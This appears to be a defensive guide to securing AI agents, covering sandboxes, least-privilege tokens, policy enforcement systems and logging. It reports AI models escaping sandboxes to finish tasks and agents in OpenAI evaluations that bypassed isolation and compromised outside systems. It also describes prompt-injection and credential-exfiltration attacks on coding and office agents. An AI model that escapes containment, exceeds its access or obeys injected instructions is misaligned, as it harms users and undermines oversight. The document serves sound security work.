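2. Revoke every credential the agent's process could reach, working from a different machine. GajShield includes cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, database passwords and login keys as well as model-provider keys.
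3. Check the services behind those credentials for actions the organization did not request, such as new accounts or software releases.
4. Remove planted hooks, tool-server definitions and startup programs, including those in developers' home directories, which uninstalling or upgrading a package can leave in place.
5. Rebuild the container or machine from a clean image with the fixed version.
6. Restore the agent's memory from a copy made before the exposure window, or review it and delete anything suspicious.
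7. Issue new credentials and reconnect the system.
8. Review code, scripts and scheduled jobs that the agent produced after the window began, since altered memory may have affected them.

Revoking the old credentials comes early because it stops an attacker who already has them. Issuing new ones has to wait until the rebuild is complete, because until then an undiscovered hook could steal them too.

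### Automatic updates and pinned versions

Quick updating can bring in malicious code. Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) reported that in March CISA added the Langflow flaw and CVE-2026-33634 to its catalogue together. The second entry was for malicious code inside Trivy, Aqua Security's security scanner. Langflow's users needed a new version as soon as possible, but someone who automatically installed a compromised version of Trivy could have been worse off than someone who had kept an older one.

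Pinning a framework to a version the team has checked protects against a compromised release, as it does for skills and tool servers. Some teams also wait several days before installing a new release, so that others can spot a malicious one first. But a five-day wait can leave a team exposed for five more days to every flaw the release fixes, and the first attack on Langflow came less than a day after the flaw was published.

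The choice between automatic and manual updates depends on who will do the checking. OpenClaw published roughly six advisories a day in early 2026, more than an individual user can realistically review. For most individuals, automatic updates are probably safer, because published flaws are much more common than compromised releases.

A company running agents on servers can pin its versions and delay ordinary releases, but install a security fix as soon as someone has confirmed from the maintainers' own advisory that the release is genuine and contains the fix. If the server is open to the internet, the company can disconnect it during that check. Pinning versions without assigning someone to follow advisories is the worst arrangement, because known flaws accumulate in the pinned version.

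Automatic updates can also change how an agent behaves, as happened when Claude Code made auto mode the default. A team that relies on human approval should set the mode explicitly and check it after each update.

### Behavior that no update will change

Some of the risks described earlier have no patched version because the vendor considers the behavior intended. Examples are the way MCP's SDKs start local servers, what Claude Code runs after a trust decision, and AgentCore's command permission. A scanner that compares version numbers with advisories will not flag them. The NSA writes that MCP's wider risks, such as one agent accepting another's output without checking it, are not "isolated problems that can be patched at the interface or endpoint level."

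An organization has to manage such behavior through its own settings and permissions. It can record each case in the inventory, with the setting that limits it and the person responsible for that setting. It needs to check these entries after every update because a new version may weaken the protection, as happened when Claude Code dropped the option to trust a folder without its tool servers.

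## Running agents in a sandbox

Updates remove known flaws, and careful settings restrict some of what vendors designed agents to do. A sandbox reduces the damage from whatever remains, including undiscovered flaws. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. The sandbox's limits then have to hold whether the model makes a mistake, follows an injected instruction or pursues a goal of its own.

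### What a sandbox must limit

A sandbox needs to control files, network connections, processes, credentials and resources. File limits treat reading and writing separately, because an agent may need to read a file it has no reason to change. Network limits determine which outside addresses a command can reach.

The limits on a sandboxed command must also apply to every program it starts, and must prevent those programs from acting through an unconfined program. For example, Anthropic warns that giving a sandboxed command access to the Docker socket effectively gives it access to the host.

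A sandbox may leave credentials readable, so they need separate protection. Claude Code's sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so it hides only the files and environment variables that someone has listed. Resource limits cap memory, processor time and the number of processes, so that a runaway command cannot bring down the machine.

File and network limits depend on each other. An agent has to read the project it is working on, so with unrestricted network access it could send the source code to an outsider. If only the network is restricted, the agent could change a program or startup file that the user later runs outside the sandbox.

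Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt. The prompt looked like routine work, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the agent's own user, a classifier would have had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment could have stopped the theft, by keeping the credential file out of reach and blocking the outgoing request.

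### Operating-system restrictions, containers and virtual machines

The main types of sandbox differ in how much they share with the host, the machine they run on. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to files, memory and devices. A flaw in a shared kernel could let code in the sandbox take over the host. The table draws mainly on Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*.

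| Type | What it shares with the host | Cost | Suitable use |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Operating-system restrictions | The kernel, installed programs and many files | Very little slowdown; simple setup | One developer working on familiar projects |
| Container | The kernel and any folders the operator shares | Little slowdown; needs careful configuration | Build servers and teams that want a standard environment |
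| Container with gVisor | Limited access to the kernel, and any shared folders | Depends heavily on the work | Untrusted content, or several customers on one server |
| Virtual machine | The hardware and any shared folders | Highest overhead | Unfamiliar projects, or a policy that requires a separate kernel |

gVisor is software that handles most of a container's requests itself, so that they never reach the host's kernel. Pure computation runs at nearly full speed, and simple requests take about twice as long. Work that opens and closes many files can be 10 to 200 times slower, which could matter for a project with thousands of small files.

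A virtual machine has its own kernel, yet Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 megabytes of extra memory. A virtual machine's security still depends on the hypervisor, the software that separates it from the host, and Anthropic warns that a virtual machine is not automatically safer than gVisor.

The protection a container offers depends on its setup. An operator who shares a home folder with the container also shares any credentials stored in that folder. The container software can also have flaws, and 39 of the 470 OpenClaw advisories concerned the container boundary.

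Docker's *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* argues that operating-system restrictions confine only the agent's process, so the agent still needs the host to install packages and run code. Docker is promoting its own alternative, but Claude Code's documentation confirms the difficulty, listing Docker, most database drivers and some testing tools among the programs that do not work normally inside its sandbox.

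Teams can also run an agent's sandbox inside a container. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that the container may lack features the inner sandbox needs. The inner sandbox may then silently fall back to weaker protection, as CrewAI's did when Docker was unavailable, so teams should test the inner sandbox in the container they will use.

### Defaults in Claude Code, Codex and Claude Cowork

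Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. According to the vendors' documentation, its built-in isolation differs considerably from that of the two coding agents.

| | Claude Code | Codex on a user's machine | Claude Cowork |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Type | Operating-system restrictions | Operating-system restrictions | Virtual machine |
| Initial state | Off | On | On |
| What it encloses | Shell commands | Commands the model requests | Code the agent runs |
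| Where it can write | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The workspace, including temporary folders | Folders shared with the virtual machine |
| What it can read | Nearly the whole computer | Nearly the whole computer, as of April 2026 | Folders shared with the virtual machine |
| Network | No addresses approved in advance | Off | Approved addresses only |

Codex runs in a sandbox by default, while Claude Code's sandbox has to be turned on. Once it is on, the limits are similar. Claude Code then asks the user about each new network address, or asks the classifier in auto mode. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex asks before running a command that needs the network. It also recommends read-only mode for folders without version control, where a bad edit would be harder to undo.

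Both coding agents protect their own settings from sandboxed commands. Codex makes its settings folders and the project's Git folder read-only. Claude Code blocks changes to its settings files, hooks, skills and tool-server definitions, and to several files that shells and editors load automatically. Permission rules cannot lift this protection, but a user can remove it by turning off file isolation entirely.

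Claude Code runs commands without sandboxing by default if a required sandbox component is missing or if it is running on native Windows, which the sandbox does not support. An administrator can set `failIfUnavailable` so that Claude Code does not start in these cases.

When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. A saved allow rule for the command also approves the retry, so the developer who permanently approved `npm test` in the earlier example would see no prompt if the tests ran again with full access. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents these retries.

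Anthropic made Cowork's isolation permanent because office workers cannot be expected to judge shell commands. Cursor made its sandbox optional in version 2.0 on macOS. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that with the "Run in Sandbox" setting on, commands run automatically but without network access.

### Testing agents like operating systems

Pirch and colleagues tested whether such protections work in practice. They compared an agent to an operating system, with the model as an untrusted user, the framework as the kernel, and tools as the functions programs call to make requests to the kernel. A kernel enforces its limits regardless of what a user tries, so a framework should enforce its own even when an attacker controls everything the model writes.

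The researchers tested four agents. OpenClaw has the most features, IronClaw was designed with security as a main goal, and Nanobot was designed to have a small codebase. NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container. Each agent ran in a virtual machine that the researchers reset before every test, while monitoring software in the operating system detected whether the event that a protection should prevent had occurred. The researchers counted a protection as failed if the attack succeeded in any of up to three attempts.

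The table shows how many protections held, out of the tests that applied to each agent.

| Protection | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Control over what tools run | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Separation between users, skills and memory | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Sandboxing of code, settings and secrets | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
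| Limits on messages and network access | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs and security audits | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
| Total | 0 of 16 | 5 of 12 | 8 of 15 | 5 of 16 |

Three agents used a sandbox, which held in 13 of 15 tests, while their other protections held in only 5 of 28. Pirch and colleagues attribute the two sandbox failures to minor mistakes. No agent fully separated one user's data from another's or prevented unauthorized messages. A sandbox around the whole agent would not solve either problem, because the data and the messaging account are inside it.

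These results depend on settings as well as design. Neither OpenClaw nor Nanobot uses a sandbox by default. The researchers kept that default for OpenClaw but turned on Nanobot's sandbox because its documentation recommends it. A Nanobot user who kept the default would have less protection than the table suggests.

The researchers ran their main tests with an open-weight Qwen model and repeated them with other models. With GPT-5.5, 11 of the 16 attacks on OpenClaw failed, though the researchers did not adapt their prompts to the new model. In IronClaw, changing the model altered only one result. A more resistant model can partly make up for a missing sandbox, but it adds little where the framework already enforces a limit.

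The study used versions from spring 2026 and excluded coding agents, whose environments are usually more tightly controlled. Its scores therefore do not apply to Claude Code or Codex.

### A worked deployment

A company might want a coding agent to fix a failing test overnight, when nobody can approve commands. Anthropic considers Claude Code's command sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work because file tools, hooks and tool servers run outside it. The company would therefore run the whole agent framework in a small virtual machine.

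The machine is disposable. It starts from a clean image and contains a fresh clone of the repository, but no folders from a developer's computer. The agent runs without administrator rights, and the system files are read-only. The company also limits resources; Anthropic's example for a container allows 2 gigabytes of memory, two processors and 100 processes.

The project's packages have to come from the internet, so the company installs them before the agent starts. OpenAI's hosted version of Codex also has a separate setup phase, with network access and any secrets the user has configured. Codex removes the secrets and, by default, the network access before the agent starts. Packages can run code during installation, so even the setup phase should receive only the secrets it needs.

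The agent still needs an API key to reach its model. The company keeps this key in a proxy, a program outside the virtual machine that adds the key to the agent's requests and forwards them. Because the agent never holds the key, an injected instruction cannot make the agent reveal it. The instruction could still make the agent misuse the proxy, so the proxy should accept only the kinds of request the task requires.

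The virtual machine can reach the network only through the company's proxy. The proxy allows connections only to the model provider, because the packages are already installed and a separate job will collect the finished work. OpenAI requires approval for unfamiliar addresses when its own staff use Codex, but nobody will be available to give approval overnight, so the proxy refuses them.

An approved address may offer functions the task does not need. Claude Cowork had to contact Anthropic's service, which also accepts file uploads from other customers. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could lead Claude to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account there. The network filter allowed the upload because it checked only the address. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only the session's credential. The company's proxy should likewise reject any key the agent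 supplies.

Permission rules, hooks and tool-server definitions stay outside the writable workspace, in files the agent can read but not change. The company also stores the proxy's logs outside the virtual machine, because most of the agents Pirch and colleagues tested failed to protect their own logs.

When the agent finishes, its changes stay in the virtual machine until a developer has reviewed them. The separate job exports the edited lines as plain text, and the developer reads them before opening the changed project in an editor or running any of it. The task was to fix one test, so the developer should question any change to a build script, editor task or agent setting. A build server without production credentials then runs the tests again, and the company deletes the virtual machine.

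### What a sandbox leaves uncovered

Most coding agents start with fewer protections than this. In Claude Code, hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access even when the command sandbox is on. Anthropic also moved Cowork's local MCP servers out of the virtual machine because they were harder to audit there, they broke when the machine was updated, and some had to work with programs on the host. A remote tool server runs outside any sandbox on the user's machine.

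The framework itself can also carry data across the sandbox boundary, as in the Semantic Kernel file-transfer flaw. Programs on the host may do the same if they trust files that the agent produced. An editor or build tool that loads such a file runs with the user's permissions, even though the agent never left the sandbox. In July 2026, researchers reported sandbox failures in several widely used coding agents (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*; Miner, 2026, *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*).

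An agent may leave its sandbox even when no outside attacker is involved. Anthropic has seen Claude models do so to complete a task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites a more serious incident, in which agents running with reduced safeguards in OpenAI's internal evaluations bypassed their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Designers should therefore expect a capable model to test the sandbox's limits.

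Even a perfect sandbox controls only which data an agent can reach, not how the agent uses it. An agent with permission to read a confidential report and send email can still email the report. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends information flow control, which labels sensitive data and restricts where it may go. This is difficult with a language model because it mixes all its input, which makes it hard to tell which output contains labeled data.

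Isolation can also keep out a company's security software. Programs that check employees' computers for attacks cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Convenience and smaller harm

A sandbox can make an agent more convenient to use, because commands inside it need fewer approvals. Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Cursor reports that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The loss of oversight may be smaller than these figures suggest, since Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland likewise observe in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that Cursor's users stop inspecting approval requests carefully as the requests accumulate.

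Sandboxes are inconvenient mainly because they require setup and stop some tools from working. Users can exempt such a tool from the sandbox, but it then runs with their full access. Anthropic recommends first trying to allow just the folder or network address that the tool needs. A broad exemption can undo much of the protection, especially if the tool runs files that the agent can edit.

The reduction in harm is harder to measure. Neither Anthropic nor Cursor has published a comparison of actual losses with and without a sandbox. The tests by Pirch and colleagues show that sandboxes can block specific attacks, but they don't measure how often those attacks happen.

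A sandbox may have to contain harmful actions that the model's own defenses miss. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5% to 6% of cases when they made 100 attempts and adapted them along the way. Claude Code's auto mode missed about 17% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

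These rates are low enough for many tasks if a mistake can damage only a disposable copy of a project, but they are much less acceptable on a computer that holds production credentials. A developer working on a familiar project loses little by turning on the built-in sandbox. A virtual machine is worth the extra work when the agent runs unattended or opens a stranger's code.

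## Giving agents only the tools and access they need

An agent in a sandbox can still misuse anything available to it there, such as an email account its task does not require. Least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task needs, removes the unneeded access so that the agent cannot misuse it, whatever it decides to do. Noyan observes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials when they configure it, enough for every task its role might involve.

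### Five levels of least privilege

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that software should authorize each action as the agent attempts it, instead of relying on broad trust granted at the start. Least privilege can apply at five levels: which tools the model can see, when it may call each one, with which parameters, how much data each call returns, and which permissions a sub-agent (an agent that the main agent starts for part of a task) inherits.

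An agent asked to summarize an email does not need tools for sending, forwarding or deleting mail, as Iyer and Babu (2026) point out in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*. If the framework shows the model those tools while it reads a stranger's message, the user is protected only if the model refuses any injected instruction to use them. Hiding the tools works only if the framework also rejects calls to them.

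If the user also wants a reply sent, the agent will need the sending tool, but only at the end. Iyer and Babu built a system that reveals a risky tool only when the task has reached the step that requires it and a trusted source, such as the user, has confirmed the action. In their benchmark, this stopped injected text from triggering calls to high-risk tools. The protection failed when the injected text could forge the confirmation.

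An agent with access to the sending tool can send anything to anyone unless something checks the parameters. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks and found that by default they limited which tools the model could call but did not authorize the values in each call. A suitable rule for the sending tool would allow messages only to the address the user named.

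A tool should also return only the data the task requires. The six agencies' guidance gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Any extra data goes into the model's message list, and an injected instruction could then lead the agent to send it elsewhere.

A sub-agent should receive only what its part of the task needs. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent whose software sets a ceiling for the whole task before the model has read any repository text or tool output. When the main agent starts a sub-agent, it requests specific rights for it, which have to come from within the ceiling:

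rights of a sub-agent ⊆ ceiling for the task

A sub-agent that only searches for the cause of a bug could then have read access without the right to change any files.

### Narrowing a token for 40 repositories

Suppose a developer's access token allows reading, writing and administration in 40 repositories. If each kind of access to each repository counts as one right, the token grants 40 × 3 = 120 rights. The developer wants an agent to fix a bug in one repository, which requires two rights, one to read the repository and one to propose changes to it.

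| Step | Rights | What the agent can do |
| :- | -: | :- |
| Original token | 120 | Read, change and administer 40 repositories |
| Limit the token to one repository | 3 | Read, change and administer that repository |
| Remove administration | 2 | Read and change it |
| Replace writing with proposing | 2 | Read it and propose changes for a person to accept |
| Add an expiry time | 2 | The same, for one hour |
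| Give the agent its own identity | 2 | The same, under the agent's own name |

Limiting the token to one repository removes 117 rights, far more than any other step. Letting the agent propose changes instead of writing them directly leaves the count at two, but it still matters because an agent with write access could change the code everyone uses without review. Some hosting services require write access to a branch before anyone can propose a change from it. In that case, a team can protect the main branch or have a separate program submit the agent's work.

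Expiry limits how long the rights are available. If the original token's 120 rights last 90 days, or 2,160 hours, it carries 120 × 2,160 = 259,200 right-hours. The final token has two rights for one hour, so it carries two. This measure is crude because it treats reading and administration as equal, but it shows how much unused authority the agent would otherwise hold. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call from removing authority after use. An agent may have had permission for every call it made and still hold a token that a thief could use the next day.

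Giving an agent its own account makes its access easier to control, although it does not reduce that access. If the agent uses the developer's token, the hosting service records its actions under the developer's name. A separate account lets investigators distinguish the agent's actions from the developer's, and lets the company revoke the agent's access without locking out the developer.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a similar real case. When given one of GitHub's older, broad tokens, the GitHub MCP server offers an agent roughly 40 tools that work on every repository the user can access, and 16 of those tools can make changes. Summarizing the open issues in one repository takes only two read-only tools. A fine-grained GitHub token with read access to that repository alone would have prevented the theft of private code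 described earlier.

An agent given only the access it needs for one task may need more for the next, such as write access to repair a failing build. As *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes, MCP recommends starting with minimal permissions and requesting more when needed. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose granting the additional rights on short leases that would end automatically. Each request would use part of a limited budget, and powerful or repeated requests would use more of it. They present this as a design and leave open how well it would work in practice.

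### Policies the model cannot override

Changing tokens by hand for every task is impractical, so researchers have built software that narrows an agent's permissions automatically. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every tool call against a policy before the tool runs. The policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids a tool with certain parameters, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

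A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request, before it receives any outside material. It can propose changes as the agent gathers more information. Organizations, developers and users can add fixed rules, and the model's policy cannot permit anything those rules forbid.

In one example of how Progent works, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes also allowing tools that read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow posts only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent still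 posts the summary.

The model that updates the policy also reads untrusted text, so an attacker might persuade it to loosen the rules. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver, a program that settles such logical questions exactly, makes the comparison. Any policy that would allow a new call needs approval from a person or a preset rule.

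Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks of attacks against agents. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. They report little or no loss of usefulness, with the results shown in charts. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

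In these main tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically to simulate a user who accepts everything. The low attack rates therefore came mainly from the policies that GPT-4o wrote, not from the approval step. On AgentDojo, the initial policy without updates reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that malicious tool results could cause its update mechanism to relax those policies. The approval requirement addresses the second problem only if someone reviews the requests. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer one product.

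*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) bases its policy on existing permission groups instead of having a model write it. Services such as Gmail and Dropbox already define these groups for outside applications under OAuth, a standard for granting access without sharing a password. The agent submits its plan, and MiniScope calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers it. The user approves any new ones, and MiniScope then checks every call. It also keeps the user's credentials away from the agent.

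In tests with artificial requests for ten real applications, MiniScope added 1% to 7% to running time. When language models were asked to choose the smallest set of permissions instead, proprietary models reached 70% to 83% of the optimum and open models reached 20% to 34%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm permissions at rates of 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user, which could be a heavy burden for some people.

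MiniScope can restrict an agent only as precisely as the service's own permission groups allow. If a group allows email to any address, MiniScope will not stop an injected instruction from changing the recipient. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* adds that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the smallest sufficient set of permissions is unique. One sufficient set might let the agent read all of a user's mail and another might let it change the user's calendar, and neither clearly grants less privilege.

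*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) restricts which tools the agent has available at each step. It controls visibility and timing, while Progent's main strength is its control of parameters. Shi and colleagues showed why parameters matter by testing an older filter that removed unneeded tools before a task began. The filter stopped fewer attacks than Progent and reduced usefulness more, because it could only block a tool entirely or allow every use of it.

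Progent's attack rates and MiniScope's permission counts measure different things, so they do not show which system is safer. MiniScope suits online accounts whose permission groups are already narrow, while Progent suits tasks where the danger depends on the recipient, file path or amount of money.

### Teaching the model to choose weaker tools

Enforcement limits what an agent can do, but within those limits the model may still choose a more powerful tool than it needs, as many models did in ToolPrivBench. Yang and colleagues tried several remedies.

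General safety training did not reliably stop agents from choosing needlessly powerful tools. Yang and colleagues used a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests, which is a different skill from choosing a tool with only the power needed for a harmless one. The method worked well for refusals, but the rate at which a Qwen model chose needlessly powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%, while a Mistral model's rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%.

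Instructing models to follow least privilege and retry weaker tools reduced the problem, but the effect faded once those tools had failed. Targeted training worked better. The researchers first trained models on examples of good choices, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with weaker tools and penalized early use of powerful ones. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The researchers tested the training only on small Qwen models, in tasks built much like the training examples.

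In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested whether models would choose better if they could see how powerful each tool was. They ran eight models on all 544 ToolPrivBench tasks. Each tool description ended with a label that classed the tool as read, write or administer and gave it a privilege cost from 1 to 10.

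The labels reduced early use of powerful tools in every model where it was a substantial problem. Qwen3.5-397B's rate fell from 38.4% to 19.1% with the labels, and to 2.9% when the researchers added the least-privilege instruction. Labels about response time, in the same format, did not lower the rate in any model, so the information about privilege caused the reduction.

Much of this improvement came from agents only delaying their use of a powerful tool, because ToolPrivBench does not count that use once an agent has tried all three weaker tools. In one task, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels, it switched to a powerful tool after one error. With labels, it tried each of the three weaker tools once and then used the same powerful tool. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked.

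The table therefore shows the share of tasks that each model completed without using a powerful tool at all.

| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.4% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.8% | 14.0% | 24.4% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1% | 41.4% | 63.4% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
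| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

A model can have a low figure without using powerful tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, which is safe but leaves the task unfinished. Llama did worse with labels because it called nonexistent tools more often.

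A team can add labels and instructions with little effort and without retraining a model. They cannot replace enforcement, because the model may not follow them, and an attacker who can alter tool descriptions could also falsify the labels. If a powerful tool would do serious damage, the framework should withhold it or block the call. Labels are most useful when an agent legitimately has both powerful and less powerful tools and needs guidance in choosing between them.

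### What human approval adds

When a policy cannot settle whether an action is acceptable, the usual safeguard is to ask a person. Those who doubt how well this works often rely on Anthropic's figure, mentioned earlier, that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, for example, cite it without naming the company.

The figure shows that these prompts seldom stopped anything, but not that users were careless, because most of the actions an agent proposes may be harmless. Suppose 1,000 prompts include ten harmful actions, and users approve 930 and refuse 70. The 70 refusals could include all ten harmful actions or none of them, and the approval rate would be 93% either way. A reviewer who refused only the harmful actions would have approved 99%.

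To judge the value of approval, researchers would need to know what share of harmful actions users refuse, and which refusals were for safety rather than because the user wanted the work done differently. The 93% figure covers only actions that produced a prompt, not those that a saved rule allowed. It may not apply to other products or to people who are not programmers.

In one of Progent's tests, a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion of it, and no attack succeeded. But the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would reject unlimited payments and unknown recipients. The result therefore doesn't show how well approval works with a typical reviewer.

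Zhu and colleagues describe how current products ask users for approval. Some ask before every tool call and show the function and its parameters. This gives the user a chance to catch any bad action, but it requires constant attention and leads to decision fatigue. Others ask only before risky actions, such as network access, so the user makes fewer, more meaningful decisions. But someone has to classify the risks beforehand, and a series of low-risk actions can add up to a harmful one. Connectors for services such as Gmail often ask only once, when the user connects the account.

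Automated review replaces the person with another model or a set of rules. It can check every action without fatigue. But a reviewing model makes mistakes, as Claude Code's classifier does, and an attacker may be able to deceive it too. Filters that match the text of commands have also proved unreliable.

For most work, it is best to block whatever the task never needs, let automated review handle routine actions, and keep approval prompts for the few actions that could cause serious harm or are hard to undo. Users may need only a few prompts, since only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. Each prompt should describe the action's effect, such as who will receive which file, because users can't judge much from a tool's name alone.

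### The six agencies' advice and the use of logs

The joint guidance CISA (2026) announced on May 1 is stricter than most vendors' positions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Many companies already use coding agents on production software, which is hard to reconcile with this advice.

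The agencies recommend checking identity and authorization again for each request, because an approval from the start of a session may no longer be appropriate. In one of their scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments.

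Its advice on credentials follows the same steps as the 40-repository example. Each agent should have its own identity and keys, with access only to the resources and operations its task needs. Credentials should expire when the task is complete, and an agent should receive credentials for high-impact actions only when it needs them. Agents must not change their own privileges. If one agent passes rights to another, the grant should have an expiry time and leave a record of who granted what.

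The agencies recommend an approved list of tools and versions, and default settings that make an agent stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. They also suggest dividing work among separate roles, so that the agent that reads information is not the one that acts on it. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting important records. An organization should give an agent limited access at first and expand it only as the agent proves reliable.

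Logs help an organization check whether its permissions are still right. The guidance recommends recording each tool an agent uses, the information it retrieves and any change to its privileges, in a form people can read. A useful entry for a tool call would include the agent, the person it was working for, the call's parameters, the result of the policy check and any approval, with passwords and keys removed.

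Comparing these records with the permissions an agent holds shows which ones it has not used. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. An unused permission may still be needed for a rare task, such as restoring a backup, so someone should ask whether it is needed before removing it, or make it available on request.

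The log should also include refused calls. If an agent keeps requesting the same harmless action, its policy may be too narrow. A sudden request to email a stranger may be the first sign of an injected instruction.

The agencies warn that agents produce very large, repetitive logs, and that a tool may act outside the area an organization monitors, so investigators also need the records of the service that carried out the action. The agent should have no write access to any of these logs, and a person should review every request to delete them.
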